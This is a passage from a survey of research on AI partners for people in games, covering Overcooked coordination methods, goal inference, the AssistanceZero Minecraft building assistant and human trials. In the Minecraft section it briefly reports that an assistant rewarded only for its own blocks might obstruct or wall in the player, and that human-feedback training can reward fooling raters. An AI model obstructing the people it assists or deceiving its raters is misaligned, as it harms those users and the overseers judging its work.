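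| Varied network designs, without early snapshots | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Simulation suits this test well because everything except the training partners stays the same. The early snapshots must therefore be why the team with the human clone delivers more than twice as many soups. The snapshots also matter more than the number of partners. Training with four agents and their early snapshots yields 8.4 soups with the human clone, compared with 4.7 for training with 32 agents and no early snapshots. Increasing the population from 32 to 128 agents adds almost nothing.

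The likely reason is that people, like half-trained agents, often stand still or get in the way. When Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with 114 people, the humans moved rarely, unlike fully trained partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play or clone-trained agent. Participants also preferred it, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

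The pool still has a weakness, because every partner in it learned from the same reward. Some are bad at making soup, but none has any other aim, whereas a person might dislike fetching plates or enjoy filling the pot. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) addresses this by giving partners unusual preferences, such as a bonus or a penalty of 5 points for picking up an onion from the dispenser, but someone still has to think of those preferences. Strouse and colleagues add that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

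Rather than hope that separate runs turn out differently, a designer can reward the difference. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a bonus to each partner's reward when it does something that the population as a whole rarely does:

bonus = −α log π̄(*a* | *s*)

Here π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, and α sets the weight of variety relative to the reward for soup. If the population goes clockwise 90% of the time in some position, a partner receives 2.3α for going counterclockwise and only 0.1α for going clockwise. The formula rewards unusual actions even when they don't reflect a different strategy. A partner that dithers in front of the pot can therefore score well on variety, but learning to cope with dithering doesn't teach an agent how to deal with someone who has a different plan.

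*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* instead favors partners that play well with their own copies and badly with the existing partners. This produces different conventions, but a partner can also score badly with the existing partners by recognizing them and sabotaging the game. The method therefore also trains partners to keep playing sensibly from positions that a mixed pair has reached.

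### Generated partners and generated kitchens

A finite pool of training partners has gaps between its members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that fills these gaps with a learned model. The model learns to compress recorded games into a short list of numbers that describes how the partner played, and to turn such a list back into a policy. Picking new numbers gives a new partner, perhaps one that cooks like one recorded agent and moves like another, so the agent being trained can have a different partner in every game. If some recordings of human players are available, the designers can find the range of numbers that describes how people play and draw more partners from it.

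GAMMA gets more use out of a small amount of human data, which helps because such data is expensive. But the model can only blend strategies that appear in its training data. If no recorded partner ever passes onions across the counter, there is little reason to expect a generated one to do so. A blend of two sensible strategies may also not be sensible. For example, blending a cook who moves clockwise around the kitchen with one who moves counterclockwise could produce a cook who keeps reversing direction.

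*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) goes back to self-play but varies the kitchen. A program generates a huge number of kitchens, so an agent and its copy keep having to cook somewhere new. A rule like "go clockwise" is enough in a single kitchen, but an agent in a kitchen it has never seen needs something more general, such as stepping aside when the corridor is blocked or doing whichever job its partner has left. Carroll and colleagues proposed this experiment in 2019, reasoning that it might force agents to learn the same conventions that people use.

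Varying the kitchens removes habits tied to one floor plan, but a habit that works in every kitchen can survive. Suppose both copies of the agent always step to their right when they meet head on. Training in varied kitchens won't correct this habit, because it works in all of them, and a human who steps to the left will still collide with the agent. Varied partners and varied kitchens therefore solve different problems, and there is no obvious reason not to combine them.

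### What the original kitchens test

Self-play agents may fail mainly because they find themselves in unfamiliar situations, which would explain why training in varied kitchens helps. Gessler and colleagues concluded this in *OvercookedV2* after widening the range of starting positions, and Carroll and colleagues had already raised the possibility. If so, an agent may score well with strangers in the original game because it has seen a lot of the kitchen, rather than because it understands its partner, though that familiarity is still useful in a companion.

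Other findings also suggest that the five kitchens are an uneven test. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) notes that each cook in Asymmetric Advantages can make soup alone, so a decent score there doesn't require cooperation. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) found distinct styles of play among partners only in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Partners in the other three kitchens behaved much alike, which leaves an agent little to adapt to.

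More importantly for game companions, both cooks in the standard game know the recipe. The agent may have to work out its partner's habits and next move, such as which way they will turn or which pot they will use, but none of the methods described so far had to infer the partner's ultimate goal.

OvercookedV2 comes closer because the game draws the recipe at random and shows it to only some of the cooks. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) distinguishes two ways for the others to learn it. In some tasks, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe and means the same thing to everyone. In others, the informed cook has to signal the recipe through its behavior. A pair that trains together can settle on a signal that a newcomer wouldn't understand, such as standing by the left counter to mean onions. Self-play can therefore create private habits in communication as well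 as in movement. However, the hidden goal is still only one item from a short menu.

### MindZero: helping with a hidden goal

Construction is a game that tests goal inference directly. A simulated player moves around a ten-by-ten grid with up to 20 obstacles and eight objects of different colors. The player wants to put two particular objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. A helper on the same grid sees every move but doesn't know which pair the player wants. If it guesses correctly, it can fetch one object while the player gets the other.

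MindZero, the method of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, trains a language model that can read images to make this guess. At every step, the model gets a picture of the grid and the player's path so far, and proposes two possible pairs with a probability for each. The reward for a proposal is

*R* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub> [log *P*(actions | *g*<sub>i</sub>) + log *P*(*g*<sub>i</sub>)] − Σ<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub>

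where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to goal *g*<sub>i</sub>. A planner estimates *P*(actions | *g*<sub>i</sub>), the chance that someone with that goal would have moved as the player did. *P*(*g*<sub>i</sub>) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, which is the same for every pair in Construction. The last term, the entropy, is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The true goal doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, which is why training needs no labels.

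The formula penalizes both premature certainty and indecision, as an invented example shows. Suppose the player's moves have a probability of 0.20 if the goal is red and blue, and 0.05 if it is red and green. Leaving out *P*(*g*<sub>i</sub>), which is constant here, a model that puts all its belief on red and blue gets a reward of log 0.20, or −1.61. A model that splits its belief evenly also gets −1.61. The best possible reward is −1.39, for giving red and blue a probability of 0.8, which is what Bayes' theorem gives when both goals start out equally likely.

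Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 recorded games that weren't labeled with the players' goals. The model produces 32 answers for each scene, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above average more likely. After training, the model no longer needs the planner to judge its guesses and can answer in a single pass, which makes it fast enough to use during play. A separate program then chooses the helper's moves by averaging the value of each move over the model's guesses.

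They measure the benefit as

speed-up = *T*<sub>human</sub> / *T*<sub>collab</sub> − 1

where *T*<sub>human</sub> is the time the player takes while the helper stands still, and *T*<sub>collab</sub> is the time with help. If a task takes 60 steps alone and 48 with help, the speed-up is 25%. If the helper carries off the wrong object and the task takes 66 steps, it is −9%.

Across 20 test games, each played with three random seeds, the trained models achieved speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, depending on their size. The same models gave almost no help before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded, produced no speed-up. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up before the game ended, so even being right half the time would have been of little use.

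However, the comparison favors MindZero. Its instructions included the hint that the player always goes for the nearer of the two objects first, which is true of this simulated player. The general-purpose models didn't get this hint, which rules out many pairs as soon as the player picks something up. The simulated player also pauses after every step while carrying an object, so the helper can save more time.

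A second test took place in simulated apartments, where the player might be setting a table or loading a dishwasher and the helper has to infer which objects the player needs, how many and where they go. The best MindZero model scored 19.1%, against 17.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.3% for MindZero's own model before training. MindZero's lead over the best general-purpose model was very small here, although it used a far smaller model than most of its rivals. The simulation result held up well when twelve volunteers took the player's role. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

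Zhang, Lu and colleagues warn of large penalties for committing too early to a wrong guess, because the helper works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course. They don't measure this penalty separately, but other results from the apartments suggest it exists. Helping with a randomly chosen goal slowed the player down by 2.2%. Limiting the model to proposing a single goal cut the speed-up from 19.1% to 10.3%. Removing the entropy term, which discourages overconfidence, cut it to 5.2%.

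### Language models as cooking partners

Language models can also try to predict a partner in Overcooked-AI, where the goal is known. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this without putting the prediction into words. Before each decision, the model produces ten vectors, which are lists of numbers in its internal format. Training rewards the model only for how closely these match vectors taken from the partner's actual written reasoning, not for soups delivered. The idea is that a vector can keep several possibilities open, whereas a sentence such as "my partner is fetching a plate" commits the model to one.

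ToM2Vec raised the average score across three kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. Training the model to write out the partner's reasoning in words gave only 97.6. An agent that could read its partner's actual intentions scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half the gain that came from knowing those intentions perfectly.

Training also helped with partners the agent had not trained with, adding 17 points on average alongside GPT-5.4. But replacing the original partner with GPT-5.4 raised the untrained agent's score by about 72 points, so the partner's skill mattered far more than the agent's ability to predict the partner. When asked which subtask the partner was working on, the trained agent was right 62% of the time, compared with 53% before training and 17% for random guessing. The agent was inferring only the next few moves, and all the partners were other language models.

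Consulting a language model before every move is slow, so the policy-tree method of Zhang, Liang and colleagues uses one only during training. The language model writes a tree of if-then rules for predicting the partner's actions and responding to them. A program plays a game with these rules and records what happened. The language model then reads the record, looks for a branch that did harm and rewrites it. The new rules replace the old ones if they score at least as well. Because the finished tree runs without the language model, the delay before each decision is 97% shorter than for agents that consult one during play.

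The table shows scores with six AI partners, averaged over both starting positions. CausalPlan is the best of the earlier language-model agents in this test.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | CausalPlan | Policy tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 156 | 173 | 165 | 172 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 137 | 146 | 154 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 33 | 40 | 59 | 107 | 117 |
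| Asymmetric Advantages | 171 | 156 | 147 | 240 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 21 | 38 | 29 | 49 | 49 |
| Average | 99 | 109 | 109 | 144 | 154 |

Zhang, Liang and colleagues report a gain of 35.4% over the average of eight other methods, some of them weak. The gain over CausalPlan is about 6%. The table also shows that results depend heavily on the test partners. Fictitious Co-Play beats self-play by only 10% here, a much smaller gap than its success with people might suggest, and it does worse than self-play in Asymmetric Advantages.

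### Simulated players and real ones

All these scores depend on who plays the partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared clones with the people they imitate, by the share of soups each player delivered and the share of onions each put in the pot. In three kitchens, the clones showed only part of the range of behavior seen in people. Playing badly with the missing kinds of player would not lower an agent's score in a test with clones.

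One response is to build better clones. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) have a model generate a short description of what the player might be thinking, such as "moving left to coordinate", and then choose actions that fit it. The model can then act differently in the same position, as people do. Agents built this way scored higher in Overcooked than other kinds of clone, but their partners were also models of human players.

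*CollabBench* (2026) uses personality theory to vary its simulated partners. Its researchers gave language models low, medium or high levels of five standard traits, such as openness, let them play, and grouped the resulting behavior into profiles. They dropped profiles whose reasoning or actions didn't fit the supposed personality. Another language model then acted out the remaining profiles, 15 for each kitchen. Scores in Overcooked were 23.1% lower with these varied partners than with the usual uniform partner, which suggests tests with a single kind of partner make agents look better than they are.

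The researchers then trained a small model with these players, rewarding both the game score and a friendly manner. Its average Overcooked score rose from 86 to 101 in the five kitchens it had trained in. GPT-5.2 scored 136 without this training. Ratings for helpfulness, trust and empathy also rose, but the language model that gave the final ratings had also simulated the players. A test with fifteen volunteers in a household game was a better check. They finished faster with the trained model than with the original, and rated it much higher than a version trained for speed alone, which they found efficient but cold.

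To check that the profiles were robust, *CollabBench* had a different language model act them out, and the scores correlated at 0.82. The results therefore don't depend much on which of the two models plays the part. Both models could still play unlike people, because language models learn from similar text and may share misconceptions about how an anxious or careless player behaves.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues made a rare direct comparison by testing versions of the policy tree with both AI partners and people, and the two tests favored different versions. One version chose actions without using the prediction of what the partner would do. With AI partners, it averaged 155 points against the full method's 154 and scored higher in three of the five kitchens. With people, the full method had the higher average in all five, although not every difference was statistically significant.

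## The Minecraft building assistant: training, simulation and human trial

Earlier Minecraft assistants mostly worked from language. Meta AI (2019) released CraftAssist, a research platform in which players use text chat to direct an assistant that can move, build and destroy blocks. Bara, CH-Wang and Chai collected conversations for MindCraft between pairs of people working on shared tasks, and recorded what each person believed about the world and about their partner. IGLU, a 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also dealt with understanding language during joint work. Laidlaw and colleagues removed language altogether, so their assistant relies only on the player's actions.

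### The building game

Laidlaw and colleagues call their test the Minecraft Building Assistance Game. The player and the assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. At every timestep, each can wait, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place a block of a chosen type. There are over 20,000 possible actions, which seems to include handing blocks to the other player, an action useful only in a version of the game with limited materials. Few actions are valid at any moment, because players can reach only nearby cells and cannot break air.

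The houses come from the CraftAssist project, which asked people to build any house they liked. A house in the game can measure at most 9 by 8 by 8 cells, so Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones. There are about 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. The assistant is never tested on a house it trained on, but the training and test houses come from the same collection.

Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each wrong change loses one. Breaking a block that doesn't belong in the house counts as correct. Placing the wrong type of block in a cell that should hold a block earns nothing. As in any assistance game, the player and the assistant share the reward, so the assistant also gets credit for the player's blocks.

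Minecraft is too slow for reinforcement learning, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast. It can also connect to the real game when a person wants to play.

### Why standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, using a fixed human model as the player. The assistant easily learned to build the target house when it was shown the design. When the design was hidden, the assistant contributed 0.0% of the house, and the simulated player needed 203 block actions, compared with 200 when building alone.

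The scoring rule helps explain this. If a correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a block that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so building raises the score only when the assistant is right more than half the time. Early in training the assistant is nearly always wrong, and waiting loses no points, so the clearest lesson is to stop building. It then has few chances to learn how to build well.

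The reward is also very noisy. It includes the player's blocks, which the assistant can influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess about a hidden house sometimes loses a point. PPO had to use this one number to learn both what the house looked like and how to help build it.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block helped a little. The best of 21 versions built 7.2% of the house and cut the player's actions to 191. The worst did more harm than good, with a contribution of −14.4%.

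Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks "could be dangerous". The assistant can't earn points for blocks the player places, so it may gain by keeping the player from building, for example by standing in the way or rushing to take the easy blocks. Under a shared reward, a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

The usual measures might not reveal such behavior, because an assistant that walled the player in and finished the house alone would still build much of it and save the player many actions. Experimenters therefore also need to ask players whether they felt helped.

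### How AssistanceZero plans for a hidden house

AssistanceZero treats predicting the house and choosing an action as separate tasks. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Tree search requires knowing what position each move leads to and what reward it earns. The rules of chess determine both, but in the building game the next position depends on what the player does, and the reward depends on a house the assistant cannot see.

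AssistanceZero's network estimates the missing information. It takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a policy, which gives the probability of each action the assistant might take
- a value, which estimates the total future reward from the current position
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the player's next action

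To keep the enormous number of possible houses manageable, the network predicts the goal by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 in all, rather than listing candidate houses. It revises these probabilities as the game goes on.

During training, the assistant runs 100 short simulations before it acts. Each one works as follows:

1. From the current history *h*, choose the assistant action *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* π(*a* | *h*) √(Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*h*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*)). Here *Q* is the average result of trying *a* so far, π is the network's policy, *N* counts how often the search has tried each action, and *c* sets how much to explore. The second part of the formula favors actions that look promising to the network but have had few tries.
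2. Draw an action for the player from the predicted probabilities, and work out the position after both actions.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the houses that the network considers possible.
4. Repeat these steps from the new position until the search reaches one it has not examined before.
5. Use the network to estimate the value of that position, and update *Q* for all the actions that led there.

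After the last simulation, the assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often.

As an invented example of the averaging in step 3, suppose a cell is empty, and the network gives a 70% chance that it should hold stone, 20% that it should stay empty and 10% that it should hold glass. Placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and placing glass has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The search therefore treats stone as a good choice even in games where it turns out to be wrong, while PPO uses only the point lost in those games.

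The search handles the player's moves slightly differently from the assistant's. The player knows the house design, so only the player's moves provide evidence about it. When the simulated player places a block, the search updates its prediction of the design before estimating the reward for that block.

### Training the network

The assistant plays 256 games at once, stores what happened and then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs were. The loss averages five terms over the timesteps:

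*L* = λ<sub>1</sub> *D*(π<sub>search</sub> ‖ π) + λ<sub>2</sub> (*V* − *G*)<sup>2</sup> − λ<sub>3</sub> log *p*(θ | *h*) + λ<sub>4</sub> *D*(*p*(θ | *h*) ‖ *p*<sub>old</sub>(θ)) − λ<sub>5</sub> log *p*(*a*<sub>H</sub> | *h*)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and each λ is a weight.

- The policy term moves the network's policy towards the choices that the search made.
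- The value term penalizes the gap between the predicted future reward *V* and the reward *G* that followed.
- The goal term penalizes the network for giving the true house θ a low probability.
- The stability term keeps new goal predictions close to those the network made when it played the game. Without it, the network tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently.
- The player term penalizes the network for giving the player's actual action *a*<sub>H</sub> a low probability.

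Computing the goal term requires the true house, which the simulator can supply after each game. MindZero, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not need such labels, but its grid game has only 28 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them. Without the stability term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to 18.1%. Without the network's memory of earlier timesteps, the share fell to −0.6%. The assistant can evidently infer much less from a half-built house alone than from the sequence of actions that produced it.

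The full AssistanceZero method clearly beat PPO when both worked with the same simulated player. Its assistant built 27.0% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. AssistanceZero also trained for longer, about 8.2 million timesteps compared with 4.9 million for PPO. But PPO would probably still have failed with more training alone, because it had settled on building almost nothing.

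The finished assistant did just as well without tree search. Using only the network's policy, it built 27.3% of the house and left the player with the same 158 actions. Search therefore matters mainly during training, when the network learns from its results. This suits games, where a companion has little time to compute between moves.

### Choosing a simulated player

AssistanceZero needs a model of human behavior to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the games, the person built alone. In the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game.

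The researchers compared eight models of human players, of three kinds. Two maximized reward, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones, one trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on both. The last three combined each clone with tree search, a method called piKL. The clone predicts which actions a person might take, and the search favours those that make progress on the house.

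The table compares the two reward-maximizing models with the clone and the combined model trained on all 18 games. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
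| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took, while the PPO model assigned it about five in a million. But the clone builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate until it reaches situations its recordings don't cover. Adding search reduces its accuracy only slightly and brings its pace close to that of real people.

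The match in pace partly results from tuning a setting that controls how closely the combined model follows the clone. The model finished 39% of the house in three minutes with a looser setting and 21% with a tighter one. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value in between, which gave 26%.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight player models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst, and those trained with the combined models generally did best. The researchers chose the combined model trained on all 18 games because it predicted people well, built at a human pace and produced an assistant that also worked with other simulated players.

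The PPO player modeled people as roughly rational, since its training encouraged some randomness, and it was the worst predictor of all. This is a reason to be cautious about that common assumption. An assistant trained with such a player learns to help someone who builds most of a house in three minutes, but real people need far longer and presumably benefit from different help. Human data also proved valuable for training chat assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator based on real users' messages.

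Still, the Minecraft model learned from only five people. It has seen few styles of building and probably very little of how beginners play.

### Comparison with imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on how companies train language models. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 games played by the clone to predict a player's next action without seeing the blueprint. It acts only when it is confident about what the player would do, much like autocomplete in a code editor. The imitation-trained assistant started from that model and then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from examples of good answers.

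All three assistants helped the combined human model build houses that were absent from their training.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the player 66 actions, or 27%, which is close to the share of the house it built. So its blocks mostly replaced work the player would otherwise have done. The rise in completion from 90.0% to 92.6% is within the margin of error.

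Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for the imitation-trained assistant, so a lack of tuning does not explain its failure. But it had only nine games of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practice with the simulated player for the equivalent of thousands of games. The result shows that AssistanceZero makes far better use of a handful of recordings, but not how well imitation would do with thousands.

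The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to improve on. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this method usually asks people to compare single responses, which makes little sense here. Over half of an assistant's actions are movement, and it is hard to judge whether stepping left was more helpful than moving up. They add that language models often perform nearly as well with fine-tuning alone as with the full process.

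That is a reasonable excuse for leaving the test out, but the evidence is still missing. Their main objection to human feedback is that it rewards an assistant for fooling the people who rate it. An assistant trained only by imitation never receives ratings, so beating it provides no evidence about deception.

### The trial with 16 people

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real players. Each of the 16 participants received a different house and built it five times, first alone for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The researchers balanced the order of the four conditions across participants so that growing familiarity with the house would not favor any one condition.

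Only the participants could see the design, which appeared as a transparent blueprint over the game. The researchers did not tell them what kind of assistant they had, or even whether the assistants differed. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the helpers, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

The main measure was the number of blocks a participant placed or broke, divided by the number the same person needed alone. This corrects for differences in skill and house size. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, so it checked only for an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. With 16 participants, the result is good evidence that the assistant saves some work, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

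The ratings show a clearer difference between the assistants. On a five-point helpfulness scale, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 ± 0.3, AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% confidence intervals). AssistanceZero's lead over the imitation-trained assistant is well beyond these margins. Participants commented that the imitation-trained assistant did not help at all.

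Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero in one place as "nearly as helpful" as the expert and in another as having a "sizeable gap" to close. The second description fits better, since AssistanceZero closed only about 60% of the gap between the imitation-trained assistant and the expert. The expert, Micah Carroll, also set a high standard, having led the 2019 Overcooked study on training with human models.

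Counting block actions leaves out some of the extra effort a helper creates for the player, such as stopping to check the assistant's work or walking around it. The measure does include the effort of correcting mistakes, because breaking a wrongly placed block counts as an action.

### Learning from corrections

The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. For example, when it had built the stone walls one block too tall, the player broke a single block and the assistant then helped remove the extra row.

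This response comes from the network's predictions rather than a programmed rule. The network's input includes which player last changed each cell, so it can detect when a person has broken one of the assistant's blocks. A player who knows the design has little reason to break a correct block, so breaking one is strong evidence that the cell should be empty. The network presumably also learned from the training houses that walls tend to be the same height all round. Together, the broken block and this pattern lower the predicted probability of stone along the whole top row, so breaking the blocks there has a positive expected reward.

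Correction works partly because mistakes in this game are easy to undo. In the block example from Lazarski and Fisac, a person could only add blocks, so when the robot misread the block the person had put at the side, it finished the wrong shape. The Minecraft player can remove a block and keep building, and the assistant has hundreds of later moves in which to use what it learned.

The evidence for this behavior consists of comments and selected videos. Laidlaw and colleagues do not count how often the assistant interpreted corrections rightly or wrongly. If a player broke one block of a wall to make a window, for example, an assistant that wrongly concluded the whole row was unwanted would start demolishing the wall.

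### Players with a plan and players without one

The blueprint makes the participants' intentions unusually easy to infer. They knew exactly what the finished house should look like and had built it at least once before any assistant joined them. People who follow a familiar plan probably work in a steadier order and undo less of their work than people who make up a house as they go. Varying the order of the conditions keeps the comparison between assistants fair, but it does not remove the effect of this practice.

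The five people in the recordings used for training also followed a blueprint. An ordinary Minecraft player might put up a wall, dislike it and try a tower instead. AssistanceZero has no way to represent this change of mind, because the hidden house stays the same throughout. It would have to treat the wall as a mistake. If the player was only trying out ideas, they might not want the assistant to finish the wall quickly.

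Nobody could speak, either, which kept the test focused on inference from actions but also limited the human expert. An expert who could ask "how tall are the walls?" would probably have scored above 4.0, so the gap between the AI and a normal human helper may be wider than the gap in their ratings. An assistant that can talk also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to make that decision in conversation.

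### BlockAssist and later work

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run a second human trial in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying their approach to language models, and much of the later research on assistance games has dealt with theory or conversation.

The most direct follow-up was BlockAssist, a public version of the assistant from Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI on many people's computers. A listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows that people were uploading BlockAssist models by 13 August 2025. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant followed the AssistanceZero setup and began with only basic knowledge of the game's commands. After each game, the software used the recording to train an updated model on the player's computer. Players then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, and a public leaderboard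 tracked their progress.

The original research recorded only five players, a weakness BlockAssist could have addressed by recording a large and varied group. Gensyn promised players that "every block you place makes the assistant smarter". It could easily have tested this by comparing how many actions the assistant saved players before and after each update. Gensyn's announcement and documentation include neither this comparison nor any other measure of how much the assistant helped.

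In December 2025, Gensyn (2025) reported more than two million trained models and 165,000 users, but these totals cover its entire test network, which also ran other projects. The number of models is also a poor measure of quality, because the software made a new model after every game whether or not it was any better, and test network participants later received a bonus in the company's token sale.

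Gensyn has since shut down BlockAssist, along with CodeAssist, a programming tutor based on the same idea. According to Gensyn's *Overview*, the company closed both to shift its focus to Delphi, its prediction market platform, where people bet on future events.

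## Experiments with human players: scores and opinions

Testing whether a companion helps players requires a trial in which people play with different partners under the same conditions. Several research groups ran such trials in 2026, mostly in the Overcooked kitchens.

### How a trial works

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a typical experiment in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They recruited 73 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a practice round, they randomly assigned each person to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone then played one game of 200 timesteps, half the standard length, with each of six AI partners. After every game, they answered seven questions on a five-point scale, such as whether the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them. The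 median session lasted 34 minutes and paid $11.

The partners came in random order, so that practice would not favor whichever came last. The researchers also drew each partner at random from eight training runs of the same method, so that the result would not depend on one lucky run.

Other choices can mislead in less obvious ways. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) made the game wait until every player had chosen an action, so that the AI gained nothing from being faster. This is fair to slow players, but it removes the time pressure that makes working in a real kitchen hard. They also banned talking, which keeps the test focused on coordination through actions but rules out the easiest way for people to clear up a misunderstanding.

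Players' beliefs about their partner may also affect their opinions. McDonald and Gonzalez sent people to a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds before pairing them with an AI, and later asked whether they thought the partner was human. Players might forgive a clumsy partner more readily, or less readily, if they believe it is human.

Dropouts can also bias the scores. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited 25 people and kept the 19 who finished two 20-minute sessions. If some of the others left because a partner annoyed them, the remaining scores make that partner look better than it was.

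### What the new partners learn

Zhang and colleagues combine varied partners with varied kitchens, which an earlier attempt had done with poor results. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains agents by self-play in many generated kitchens. It then trains a new agent, again in many kitchens, with six of those agents and snapshots from earlier in their training. The new agent also has a second task, predicting what the kitchen will look like one step later. That depends partly on the partner's next move, so to predict well the agent has to learn something about the partner. Without this task, scores with unfamiliar AI partners were clearly lower.

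The trained agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot further up contains two. With a skilled AI partner, it usually puts its onion in the nearest pot and leaves the rest to the partner. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety without changing the kitchen. They pick a situation that has come up in earlier games and penalize the training partners for getting close to it:

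penalized reward = *R* − α / (distance to the blocked situation + ε)

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid its usual route has to make soup another way, and each blocked situation leads to a different one. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce useless partners, so the method blocks a situation less often the more value the partner would lose. In Counter Circuit, pairs of agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points with the full method, 119 when it chose blocked situations evenly, and 38 without blocked partners.

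Sheng and Paleja argue that meeting many kinds of partner is not enough, because the agent may become tolerant of everyone without learning what good teamwork looks like. They first train several teams with a bonus for actions that prompt a teammate to follow up:

bonus = max(*q* − ω, 0)

In this formula, ω is the predicted chance, given only the current situation, that a teammate will make a significant move within four steps. *q* is the same chance when the prediction also takes into account the agent's latest action. In an invented example, if placing an onion on the counter raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.2. A second network then learns to recognize which of the five teams a game resembles, and the final agent receives a bonus when a game starts to look more like the better teams' games.

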